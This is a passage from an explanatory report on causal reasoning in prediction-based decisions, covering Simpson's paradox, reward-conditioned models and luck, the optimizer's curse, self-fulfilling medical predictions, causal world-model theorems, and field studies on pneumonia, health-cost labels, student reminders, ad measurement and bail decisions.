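| All | 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

Let survival count as 1 and death as 0. If all patients count as equally similar, treatment scores 670 and no treatment scores 800, so the rule selects no treatment. If only patients of the same severity count as similar, the rule selects treatment for a severe patient, by 480 to 80, but no treatment for a mild patient, by 720 to 190. Treated mild patients survived at a higher rate, but the score is a sum, so an act can score higher because it was chosen more often.

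The sum also depends on the result that counts as zero, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call the aspiration level. Results above this level raise an act's score, results below it lower the score, and an untried act scores zero. The decision maker therefore repeats an act that does well enough and tries something new only when every familiar act has a negative score. No aspiration level makes the rule choose correctly for both kinds of patient in the table. If the aspiration level is h, so that u is 1 − h for survival and −h for death, the rule treats severe patients only when h is below 0.67 and mild patients only when h is above 0.88. Dividing each score by the total similarity of the cases it sums over solves this problem, because it turns the sums into the survival rates in the table.

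A score of zero is also implausible for many untried acts. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of a woman thinking of buying a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned a different one. She has never bought this house, but her experience with the other surely matters. They therefore extend the formula to measure similarity between problem-act pairs, so the results of one act can count towards the score of another. They prove that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if using a formula of this kind, but they don't prove that these choices lead to good results.

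### When a third factor influences both treatment and survival

In the hospital table, treated patients survived less often overall, but more often within each level of severity. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action taken and the outcome. Severe illness made doctors more likely to treat and patients more likely to die. Severely ill patients made up 80 per cent of the treated group, compared with 20 per cent of the untreated group.

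The doctor wants to know what would happen under an intervention, in which someone sets the treatment from outside instead of letting it depend on severity. The notation do(T = t) stands for setting treatment T to the value t. If Z is severity and Y is survival, the two quantities are:

Observed survival: P(Y | T = t) = Σ P(Y | T = t, Z = z) × P(Z = z | T = t)

Survival under an intervention: P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ P(Y | T = t, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

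Both sums run over the levels of severity. The second line, the adjustment formula, uses the same survival rates as the first but weights them by the shares of severe and mild patients in the whole population rather than among those who got treatment t. For treated patients, the observed survival rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67 per cent. Treating everyone would give 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 95 = 77.5 per cent, and treating no one would give 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65 per cent.

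The formula follows from splitting the process that produced the records into three steps. Each patient has some severity, with probability P(z). The doctor then chooses a treatment, with probability P(t | z), and the patient survives with probability P(y | t, z). The probability of a complete record is the product of these three probabilities. An intervention replaces the doctor's choice but does not change the other two steps, so P(t | z) drops out of the product.

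That derivation rests on several assumptions. Among patients of equal severity, whatever else influenced the doctor's choice must not affect survival. The hospital must record severity before treatment, so that the treatment can't have changed it. Every level of severity must include both treated and untreated patients, or one of the survival rates will be missing. The treatment must be the same in the records as under the new policy, and treating one patient must not affect another's survival, as it might if beds ran short.

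More records of the same kind can't replace the first of these assumptions. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and survival depends only on whether patients are sturdy or frail, which the hospital doesn't record. Of 1,000 severe patients, 560 are sturdy and survive, and 440 are frail and die. Doctors prefer to treat sturdy patients, so they treat 480 of them and 320 of the frail. The records then show that 480 of 800 treated patients survived, and 80 of 200 untreated patients did, as in the table. The records for mild patients also match the table if 910 of the 1,000 are sturdy and doctors treat 190 of those and 10 of the frail. Overall survival would then be 73.5 per cent whether doctors treated everyone or no one.

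Data from a million more patients at the same hospital would make the survival rates in the table more precise, but would fit both explanations equally well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general theorem that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. A trial that assigned treatment at random would distinguish the two explanations, because frailty could no longer influence who got treated. Recording frailty would also help, provided no other unrecorded factor affected both treatment and survival.

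Even when the hospital records every confounder, a network can lose one by grouping patients too coarsely. If it gave severe and mild patients similar representations, it would bring back the misleading comparison. If it divided patients very finely, many groups would contain only treated or only untreated patients, and it would have to estimate the missing survival rate from other groups. The loss for predicting survival doesn't measure how well a network balances these two problems. In a real pneumonia model, described in the next section, the care patients received distorted what the model learned about their risk.

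### Confusing luck with skill

Some systems learn to choose actions by predicting them from outcomes. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example. During training, the model receives a situation and the total reward that eventually followed, and learns to predict the action someone took. In use, an operator supplies the situation and a high target reward, and the system takes the predicted action. This approach is attractive because it turns reinforcement learning into ordinary supervised learning on recorded data.

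The method fails when rewards depend on chance. Suppose 1,000 people each chose between a sure payoff of 5 and a 10 per cent chance of 10. Half took the sure payoff and half gambled, so about 50 people received 10 and 450 received nothing. An operator seeking the best result asks the model for a reward of 10. Everyone in the records who received 10 had gambled, so a perfectly trained model gambles every time and earns 1 on average instead of the sure 5.

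The decision depends on the average reward from each act, but the model has learned how probable each act is given the reward. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids this mistake because it adds up all the results of gambling, including the 450 zeros, which gives the gamble a score of 500 and the sure payoff a score of 2,500. The chess transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues also avoided it, because its labels were an engine's estimates of the chance of winning rather than the results of single games.

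Asking for a reward of 5 would fix this example, but the same approach fails if a bad gamble sometimes gives as much reward as the safe option. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. The recorded players chose at random. A third of the games that ended with a reward of 1 came from the gamble, so a model with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average reward is (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 ≈ −0.17, although the safe action guarantees the target.

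Paster and colleagues proved when a model of this kind can reliably reach its target, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. The condition is that knowing the target was reached gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The 10 per cent gamble violates this condition, because the chance of winning is 10 per cent for gamblers in general and 100 per cent for gamblers who received 10. In a game without chance, the condition always holds, and actions that succeeded once will succeed again. Most of the standard tests for these methods had little or no randomness, which helps explain why the fault was easy to miss.

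Their remedy, called ESPER, sorts the recorded sequences of play into clusters that reflect what the player did but carry no information about the player's luck. It then replaces each reward with its cluster's average. In the first example, the gamblers would form a cluster averaging 1 and the others a cluster averaging 5, so the highest target in the data would lead to the sure payoff.

ESPER did better than the usual method on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles and new tiles appear at random. It won 81 per cent of the time, while the usual method won at most 57 per cent. Increasing the data from 5 per cent of the set to all 5 million recorded steps did not improve the usual method's results. However, ESPER has to learn a fairly good model of how the environment responds, and its training can be unstable. It also can't correct for confounding,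 because a cluster of lucky players differs from a cluster of players who acted on information missing from the records.

### Choosing the option with the highest estimate

When someone chooses the option with the best predicted outcome, that prediction tends to be too high, even if the predictions for all the options are unbiased. Suppose ten treatments each cure half of all patients, and researchers test each one on 20 people. By chance, some will cure more than ten people and some fewer. If the test were repeated many times, the highest cure rate among the ten treatments would average about 67 per cent. With 100 treatments, it would average about 77 per cent. The winning treatment would still be expected to cure only 50 per cent of future patients. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

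If the options really differ, the highest estimate tends to belong to one that is both good and overestimated. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, it is still sensible to choose the highest, and the only harm is disappointment. The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. The standard correction moves each estimate x towards the average m of all the options:

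corrected estimate = m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the error in this estimate. Suppose the treatments have an average cure rate of 50 per cent and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. One treatment cured 70 per cent of 20 patients, and another cured 58 per cent of 500. The error variances are about 125 and 5, so the corrected estimates are 53 and 57 per cent, which makes the second treatment the better choice despite its lower raw cure rate.

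Random error of this kind shrinks as the data grow, unlike the errors caused by confounding and by luck in reward-conditioned models. A fresh test of the chosen option also gives an unbiased estimate of its value. The problem is worse when a program searches a very large number of options using a learned model's scores. The model's errors are likely to be largest on options unlike its training examples, and a search for the highest score will find options that the model scores far too high. The attackers that beat KataGo similarly steered the game into positions that its network wrongly rated as safe.

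### Predictions that change later data

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Doctors who learn that a patient is at high risk may treat her differently, and her outcome then becomes part of the data for testing or retraining the model. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that influence their own targets.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine what happens when such a model does harm. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all of its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good forecast. Fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast, but they also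 respond better to radiotherapy. The numbers below are invented to fit the example, with equal numbers of each type of tumour.

| Tumour growth | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Model's prediction | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% (treated) |
| Fast | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% (untreated) |

The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it, and overall survival falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Yet it rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups of patients. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

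A useful model, by contrast, can become less accurate when people act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly assigns half of all patients a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack and the rest a 10 per cent risk. If doctors treat the high-risk half and cut their risk to 15 per cent, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the treatment prevents half of the heart attacks expected in that group.

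In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would detect the change. If the model were still calibrated after deployment, half of the patients it gives a 50 per cent chance of survival would survive, but only 30 per cent do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or it did not affect the outcome. A model that remains perfectly calibrated has therefore not improved any outcomes.

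Retraining the model would restore its calibration, but the patients' survival would not recover. The updated model would predict 30 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would lead to the same policy and produce the same data again. The predictions would be stable and correct, and they would appear to justify withholding the treatment.

This hospital's doctors had given every patient radiotherapy, so nobody could learn from its records what withholding it would do. This violates the assumption that each group includes both treated and untreated patients. Confounding wasn't the problem, because everyone had received the treatment.

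The formal results of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover only a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy follows a fixed threshold. In simulations of this setting, they varied the strength of the treatment effect and found harmful models whose AUC rose even under moderate assumptions. They don't estimate how common such models are in hospitals. They recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, because a comparison before and after deployment can also reflect other changes made at the same time.

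### When prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a good forecast. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, and the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. If carrying it is 1 unit of trouble and getting wet is 5, she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues called such choices prediction policy problems in a 2015 paper of that title.

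The general formula for the value of an act a in a situation x is

expected payoff = Σ P(y | x, do(a)) × u(a, y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. If the act can't influence the outcome, P(y | x, do(a)) equals P(y | x), which a supervised learner can estimate from past records. The act still matters, because it changes the payoff u(a, y) that goes with each outcome.

*Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2011) discusses a similar problem, in which a hedge fund analyst predicts whether the price of oil will rise. If she reasons from cases, she looks for past years with similar demand and similar conflict in the Middle East, and predicts whatever happened most often in them. Her prediction can be enough to decide whether to bet on a rise, as long as the bet is too small to move the price. If the fund's trades were large enough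 to move the price, she would need to know their effect.

People can easily mistake other decisions for this type. Suppose an official can help a hundred people and chooses those with the highest predicted risk of failure. Their risk without help may well be predictable, but the official wants to reduce it, so he needs to know how much the help would change it. People at the highest risk may be beyond help, as the student-aid case in the next section illustrates. Predicted risk is enough to choose whom to help only if people at higher risk also benefit more.

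Prediction also requires the patterns in the data to continue to hold. Someone who can't see the sky might predict rain from the number of umbrellas in the street, and this works until a shop gives umbrellas away on a sunny day. The giveaway puts more umbrellas in the street without changing the weather, so the forecast is wrong. Someone who knew that rain makes people carry umbrellas, and not the reverse, could have allowed for the giveaway.

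### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that this kind of adaptability requires causal knowledge. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision, with a known payoff, in an environment its decision doesn't affect. Prediction is enough in this setting as long as nothing changes. The agent then faces a large set of distribution shifts, each produced by an intervention on the environment, and is told which intervention occurred. If it makes the best possible decision after every shift, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including which variables cause which and all of their probabilities.

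The umbrella problem illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the agent can't see the weather and a canopy over the street blocks any rain with probability m. If the chance of rain is p, the chance of getting wet is (1 − m)p. The agent should stop carrying the umbrella when that chance falls to 20 per cent. If it stops when m reaches 0.6, we can infer that p is 0.2/0.4, or 50 per cent.

Now someone forces a barometer's needle to "low". Rain often follows a low reading, but moving the needle doesn't cause rain, so a good agent should still stop carrying the umbrella at m = 0.6. An agent that took the forced reading as ordinary evidence might raise its estimate of rain to 80 per cent and keep carrying the umbrella until m reached 0.75. The point where an agent switches decisions therefore shows whether it acts as if the barometer causes rain. Richens and Everitt's algorithm combines many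 such points to recover the full model.

Real agents are rarely perfect, so the theorem also has an approximate version. An agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible one. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered model are at most proportional to it, though weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. The recovery was checked on 1,000 small simulated environments with two hidden variables each.

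The theorem is weaker than its summary, "robust agents learn causal world models", may suggest. It applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, which no existing system has been shown to do. An agent that handles fewer of these interventions might have learned only part of the causal model. "Learn" here means only that an observer could work out the causal model from the agent's decisions. The model needn't exist as a separate component inside the agent.

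The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model from training data that don't determine it. In the hospital example, the two explanations of the records imply different actions after some interventions, so no learner could be guaranteed to adapt correctly from the records alone. The orbit model studied by Vafa and colleagues is consistent with this, since it predicted positions accurately without learning the force law that would matter if the masses changed.

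The proof also does not cover decisions that affect the payoff by changing the environment, as most medical treatments do. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to these decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents that act over many steps, but also shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result can be optimal without learning how its actions change the state of the world. How much causal knowledge an agent needs therefore depends on the range of tasks and changes it has to handle.

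### Learning to experiment from recorded data

The computer scientist Judea Pearl is associated with the argument that a system trained only on observed data can learn only correlations. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues found an exception, which is that a system can learn from records how to run an experiment and then run its own experiments when it is put to use.

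In their simplest experiment, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It was then given one variable to maximise and chose the best intervention. The researchers trained a transformer by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the expert's recorded actions. D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the transformer had to maximise E, and D was the strongest influence on it.

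The transformer earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had given the highest value or relying on correlations. The link from D to E never appeared in the training data, so the transformer can't have memorised it. It had learned a procedure for finding and using links. In a version where a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen together.

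Lampinen and colleagues then studied a harder task, in which an agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object carried a reward. Explanations in plain language helped it learn. In one variant, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three respects, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which one mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each respect, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

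Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on next-token prediction, managed a text version of this task. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. When the third feature determined the reward, the model could still discover this by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

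These findings are consistent with the argument about the hospital records because the training data were of a different kind. The expert set the variables by a fixed routine, so no hidden factor influenced its experiments. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Someone who only reads about an experiment in a scientific paper still gets experimental data, and the text that language models train on contains many such reports. Hospital records mostly contain choices that doctors made for reasons of their own. A model that copies such choices may also treat its own action as evidence about facts that only the doctor knew, a risk covered in a later section.

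The results also depend on being able to experiment during use. In a follow-up test, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that watching the variables without intervening was not enough. Their systems had few variables, no feedback loops, a practically unlimited supply of expert examples and no penalty for experimenting. A medical model that could assign treatments at random might use a learned strategy to find out whether the treatment or the patients' sturdiness explained the survival rates, but a model that can only read the records and make a recommendation could not carry it out.

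## Field studies of decisions guided by predictions

Researchers in medicine, education, advertising and the courts have studied what happens when people act on predictions, or what would have happened if they had. The strength of the evidence depends on how people came to receive the action being studied. Randomised trials assign the action by chance, while natural experiments rely on some accident that assigned it almost at random. Researchers who have only records must assume something about why people acted as they did.

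### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Hospitals would admit patients with a high predicted probability of death and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the most accurate models were rejected. On one data set, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the method used in the mushroom classifier.

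Another method in the comparison was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma was dangerous in these cases, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. In the talk slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

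A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home asthma patients who were doing well because hospitals admitted them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 per cent of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a death rate of 6 per cent. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent at home, the death rate among its asthma patients rises to 25 per cent. The radiotherapy policy in the previous section did harm in the same way.

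Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those patients received the same care, so learning the pattern improved a model's score. Caruana (2022) describes the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen to a patient under normal care, which is what the model predicts.

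The researchers could have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually intensive care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change, so the researchers chose it instead.

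Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They used a model that adds up separate scores for 46 features and a few pairs of features, and they graphed each score. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The graph for one blood test showed lower risk for patients who had not had the test, probably because doctors didn't order it for people who looked healthy. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, suggests that the networks of the 1990s had learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had not produced a rule about it.

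The evidence in this case comes only from records, not from a trial that withheld intensive care from asthma patients, so the explanation depends on what doctors know about asthma and their own hospitals. Any correction to the model depends on the same knowledge. An expert can change the asthma weight from negative to positive, but the data can't determine how large it should be, because nearly all the asthma patients got intensive care. Deleting the asthma feature may not be enough either, since the records also list wheezing, which could carry part of the same pattern.

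### Health-care costs as a label for need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores from one widely used algorithm with signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records. Their sample was about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

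The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, and Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less for the same illness. For example, the care of two people with equally severe diabetes might cost $12,000 and $7,000 a year because the first sees specialists regularly and the second struggles to get appointments. A programme that admitted patients with predicted costs above $10,000 would take only the first, even if the model predicted both costs perfectly.

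Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This study also used records, and it estimated who would qualify for the programme but not how much healthier anyone would become.

The fault here is a wrong label, which needs a different fix from confounding. Assigning patients to the programme at random would remove confounding, but judging the programme by costs would still measure the wrong thing. A better label would not have helped the pneumonia researchers, because their label was death and nobody disputed that death mattered. They lacked evidence about what would happen under different care. A single system can have both faults. An algorithm that predicted illness perfectly would find the sickest patients, but they may not be the ones who benefit most from the extra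 help.

### Students at risk and students who respond

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured how much those two groups can differ. They used two randomised trials at community colleges of the City University of New York, whose students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. The trials covered 25,167 students in 2017 and 40,638 in 2018. Students in the control groups received the colleges' usual emails, and the others also received text messages and emails urging them to file by the priority deadline in June. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017, and from 38 to 50 per cent in 2018.

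Suppose the university could remind only half of its students. An obvious plan is to remind those least likely to file, whom a model can learn to predict from past students without an experiment. The alternative is to estimate how much a reminder would change each student's chance of filing. This requires an experiment, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without the reminder.

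Athey and colleagues estimated the effects with a causal forest, a collection of 3,000 decision trees. Each tree splits the students into groups so that the estimated effect of the reminder differs as much as possible between groups. For a new student, the forest finds the earlier students who most often shared her group and compares those who received reminders with those who didn't. Like the other models in this report, it generalises by grouping, but it groups students by how they respond to the reminder, whereas an ordinary predictor would group them by outcome.

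The random assignment also let the researchers estimate the results of plans that nobody had carried out. Take a plan to remind only students under 25. In 2017 chance had given half of all students the reminders, so the trial already contained younger students who got them and older students who did not. Those students were treated just as the plan would have treated them, and counting each of them twice makes up for the half of the sample that was not. In symbols, if T is 1 for students who received reminders, π is 1 for students the plan selects, p is the chance of receiving reminders and Y is 1 for students who filed, the expected share who file under the plan is the average of

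π × (T/p) × Y + (1 − π) × ((1 − T)/(1 − p)) × Y

The researchers used a version of this formula that reduces noise, and they tested each plan on students whose data they had not used to design it.

| How to choose the half who get reminders (2017) | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Lowest predicted chance of filing | less than a third |
| Largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% |
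| Largest effect according to a simpler model | about 75% |

Reminding the students at highest risk worked less well than reminding students chosen at random. Reminding those most likely to file worked far better, and when the plan covered a large share of students, it also worked better than choosing them with the causal forest. Athey and colleagues learned this only from the experiment, and a university could not safely have assumed it beforehand.

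The simpler model shows why the students most at risk of not filing may not be those who respond most to a reminder. It assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log odds of filing. A β of 0.25 roughly reproduces the average effect in 2017. With that value, a reminder raises a 5 per cent chance of filing to 6.3 per cent, a 50 per cent chance to 56.2 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance to 92 per cent, so the effect is largest in the middle. Students who are almost certain not to file face some obstacle that a text message won't remove, and those who are almost certain to file don't need a reminder. In the actual data, students who had dropped out of college before the messages went out responded less than those who were still enrolled, and they had less reason to file.

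This model did better than the forest because it had less to learn from noisy data. Researchers can predict fairly accurately who will file, but the effect of a reminder is small and hard to measure for any narrow group. The forest's estimates exaggerated the differences between students, much as the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The simpler model used the accurate prediction as its main input, and the trial data to estimate how the response to a reminder varied with that prediction. The supervised predictor was very useful for choosing students once the trial had shown how to use it.

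The trials, run at colleges in one city, measured whether students filed by a non-binding deadline. They didn't measure whether reminders kept anyone in college. The results also don't imply that the least likely filers should be left alone, because stronger help, such as an appointment with an adviser, might have its largest effect on them. Athey and colleagues note that the pattern may differ from case to case, but they cite a similar result from marketing. Ascarza found in 2018 that a campaign to keep customers worked considerably worse when it targeted those most likely to leave than when it targeted those with the largest estimated response.

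### Advertising effects estimated from records

Very detailed records could take the place of experiments if they included every confounder, because the adjustment formula in the previous section would then apply. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether such records can replace experiments on an unusually large scale, using 663 randomised trials of advertising campaigns that ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial had about 7.3 million users.

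Each trial randomly assigned users to a group that could be shown the campaign's advertisements or a control group that could not, so comparing the two groups gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect. The researchers then ignored the control group, as if there had been no trial. They compared users who saw an advertisement with users who could have been shown one but did not see it, and adjusted for differences between them using more than 5,000 features of each user.

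They tried two methods of adjustment, both built on deep networks. Matching estimates each user's probability of seeing an advertisement and compares users whose probabilities are similar. Double machine learning predicts both who will see an advertisement and who will respond, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisements increased an action.

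| Action | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size would change decisions. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000 and the company would have earned $1 million from these customers without it. A lift of 5 per cent brings in $50,000, so the campaign loses money. A company that believed the estimate of 24 per cent would expect $240,000 and run the campaign again.

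The records failed because of how Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement. It auctions each advertising space, and the winner depends partly on a prediction of how likely the user is to respond. People who see a shoe advertisement are therefore more likely to buy shoes even without seeing it, which makes the prediction one of the confounders. The researchers' features included versions of these predictions. But the predictions change constantly, and platforms don't usually store the details of every auction, so the researchers could not fully explain from the data why one user saw an advertisement and a similar user did not. Gordon and colleagues consider this more a problem with the data than with the models, and believe that few advertisers have better data.

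The adjusted estimates were closer to the truth for some campaigns, including those aimed at new customers and those in which a larger share of users saw no advertisement. Advertising may also be a particularly hard case, because an algorithm selects who sees each advertisement using a huge amount of changing information. Adjustment might be much easier for a hospital with a written admission rule. A doctor who decides partly on how a patient looks may leave even less record of the reason than an ad auction does. In either case, the number of recorded features is a poor guide to whether they include the ones that matter.

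### Bail decisions in New York

Bail decisions are the strongest case for using predictions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. A defendant in jail can't fail to appear, so the effect of detention on that outcome is known, and the judge has to predict only whether the defendant would appear if released. This resembles the umbrella decision, where a good forecast was enough.

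In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues examined about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. The researchers estimated that following the model's ranking could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed appearances.

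Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a defendant for a reason missing from the records, such as his behaviour in the courtroom, and that defendant may have been riskier than a released one with the same file. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem with a natural experiment. Cases go to whichever judge is sitting, so different judges see similar defendants, but some judges release many more of them than others.

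In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 14 miss court. The model then picks the ten defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers treat those ten as jailed. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the researchers can count how many of the remaining 80 missed court without guessing any outcomes. If 12 did, the model chose whom to jail better than the stricter judge did.

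This comparison can test only a model that jails more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate the gains for the whole system, the researchers also had to consider releasing people whom judges had jailed. They filled in the missing outcomes for these people using released defendants with similar records, and checked how much the gains would shrink if the jailed defendants were riskier than the released ones. The headline figures therefore depend on stronger assumptions than the comparison between judges does.

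The label records only missed court appearances, but judges may also care about violent crime or racial fairness, so a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different aim. The researchers replied that arrests for every category of crime, including violent crime, would also fall if the model's ranking were used, and that a version of the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. However, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) explains that fairness is hard to verify here because it requires comparing Black and white defendants who would behave in the same way if released, and the jailed defendants' behaviour is missing. The paper develops further methods based on natural experiments to get round this.

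The study also takes the choice between jail and release as given. Detained people can lose their jobs, and a count of missed appearances doesn't include that harm. If the court could instead send reminders or pay for transport, it would face the same problem as the university, because the defendants most likely to miss court might not be the ones a reminder would help.

### What judges do with a prediction

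Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a court that follows the model, but in practice courts give predictions to judges, who can ignore them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it in bail decisions. It used quasi-experimental methods, which rely on chance differences between real cases. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have. The other 10 per cent did at least as well, so some judges may have useful information that the records lack, and a court could lose the benefit of that information by forbidding judges to overrule the algorithm.

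An algorithm also influences judges in ways that have little to do with its accuracy. Many courts receive a recommendation along with the predicted risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant later commits a violent crime. If so, two courts with the same predictions could release very different numbers of people because their recommendations are worded differently.

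Judges may also apply the same information unevenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reports an experiment in which judges read descriptions of hypothetical defendants, some with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. When judges saw the estimate, the probability of a prison sentence fell from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor ones. Because the cases were hypothetical, the size of the effect in real courts is uncertain. The checklist also describes a tool designed to help pathologists tell types of liver cancer apart. Its correct predictions made the pathologists more accurate, and its wrong predictions made them less accurate. Whether such a tool improves diagnosis overall depends partly on how often pathologists would have been right without it in the cases it gets wrong.

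### The dispute over predictive optimisation

Critics have cited such findings to argue for a general presumption against these systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. Their standard example is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue for treating such a system as "illegitimate by default" until its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

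Wang, Kapoor and colleagues identify seven problems with systems that use predictions to make decisions about people. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, as in the pneumonia case. The label may differ from what people care about, as when health costs are used to measure health needs. The people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data. Some outcomes in people's lives may be impossible to predict well. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The people affected may be unable to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to suit the measure. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these systems "fail on [their] own terms", because they don't meet the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers claim for them.

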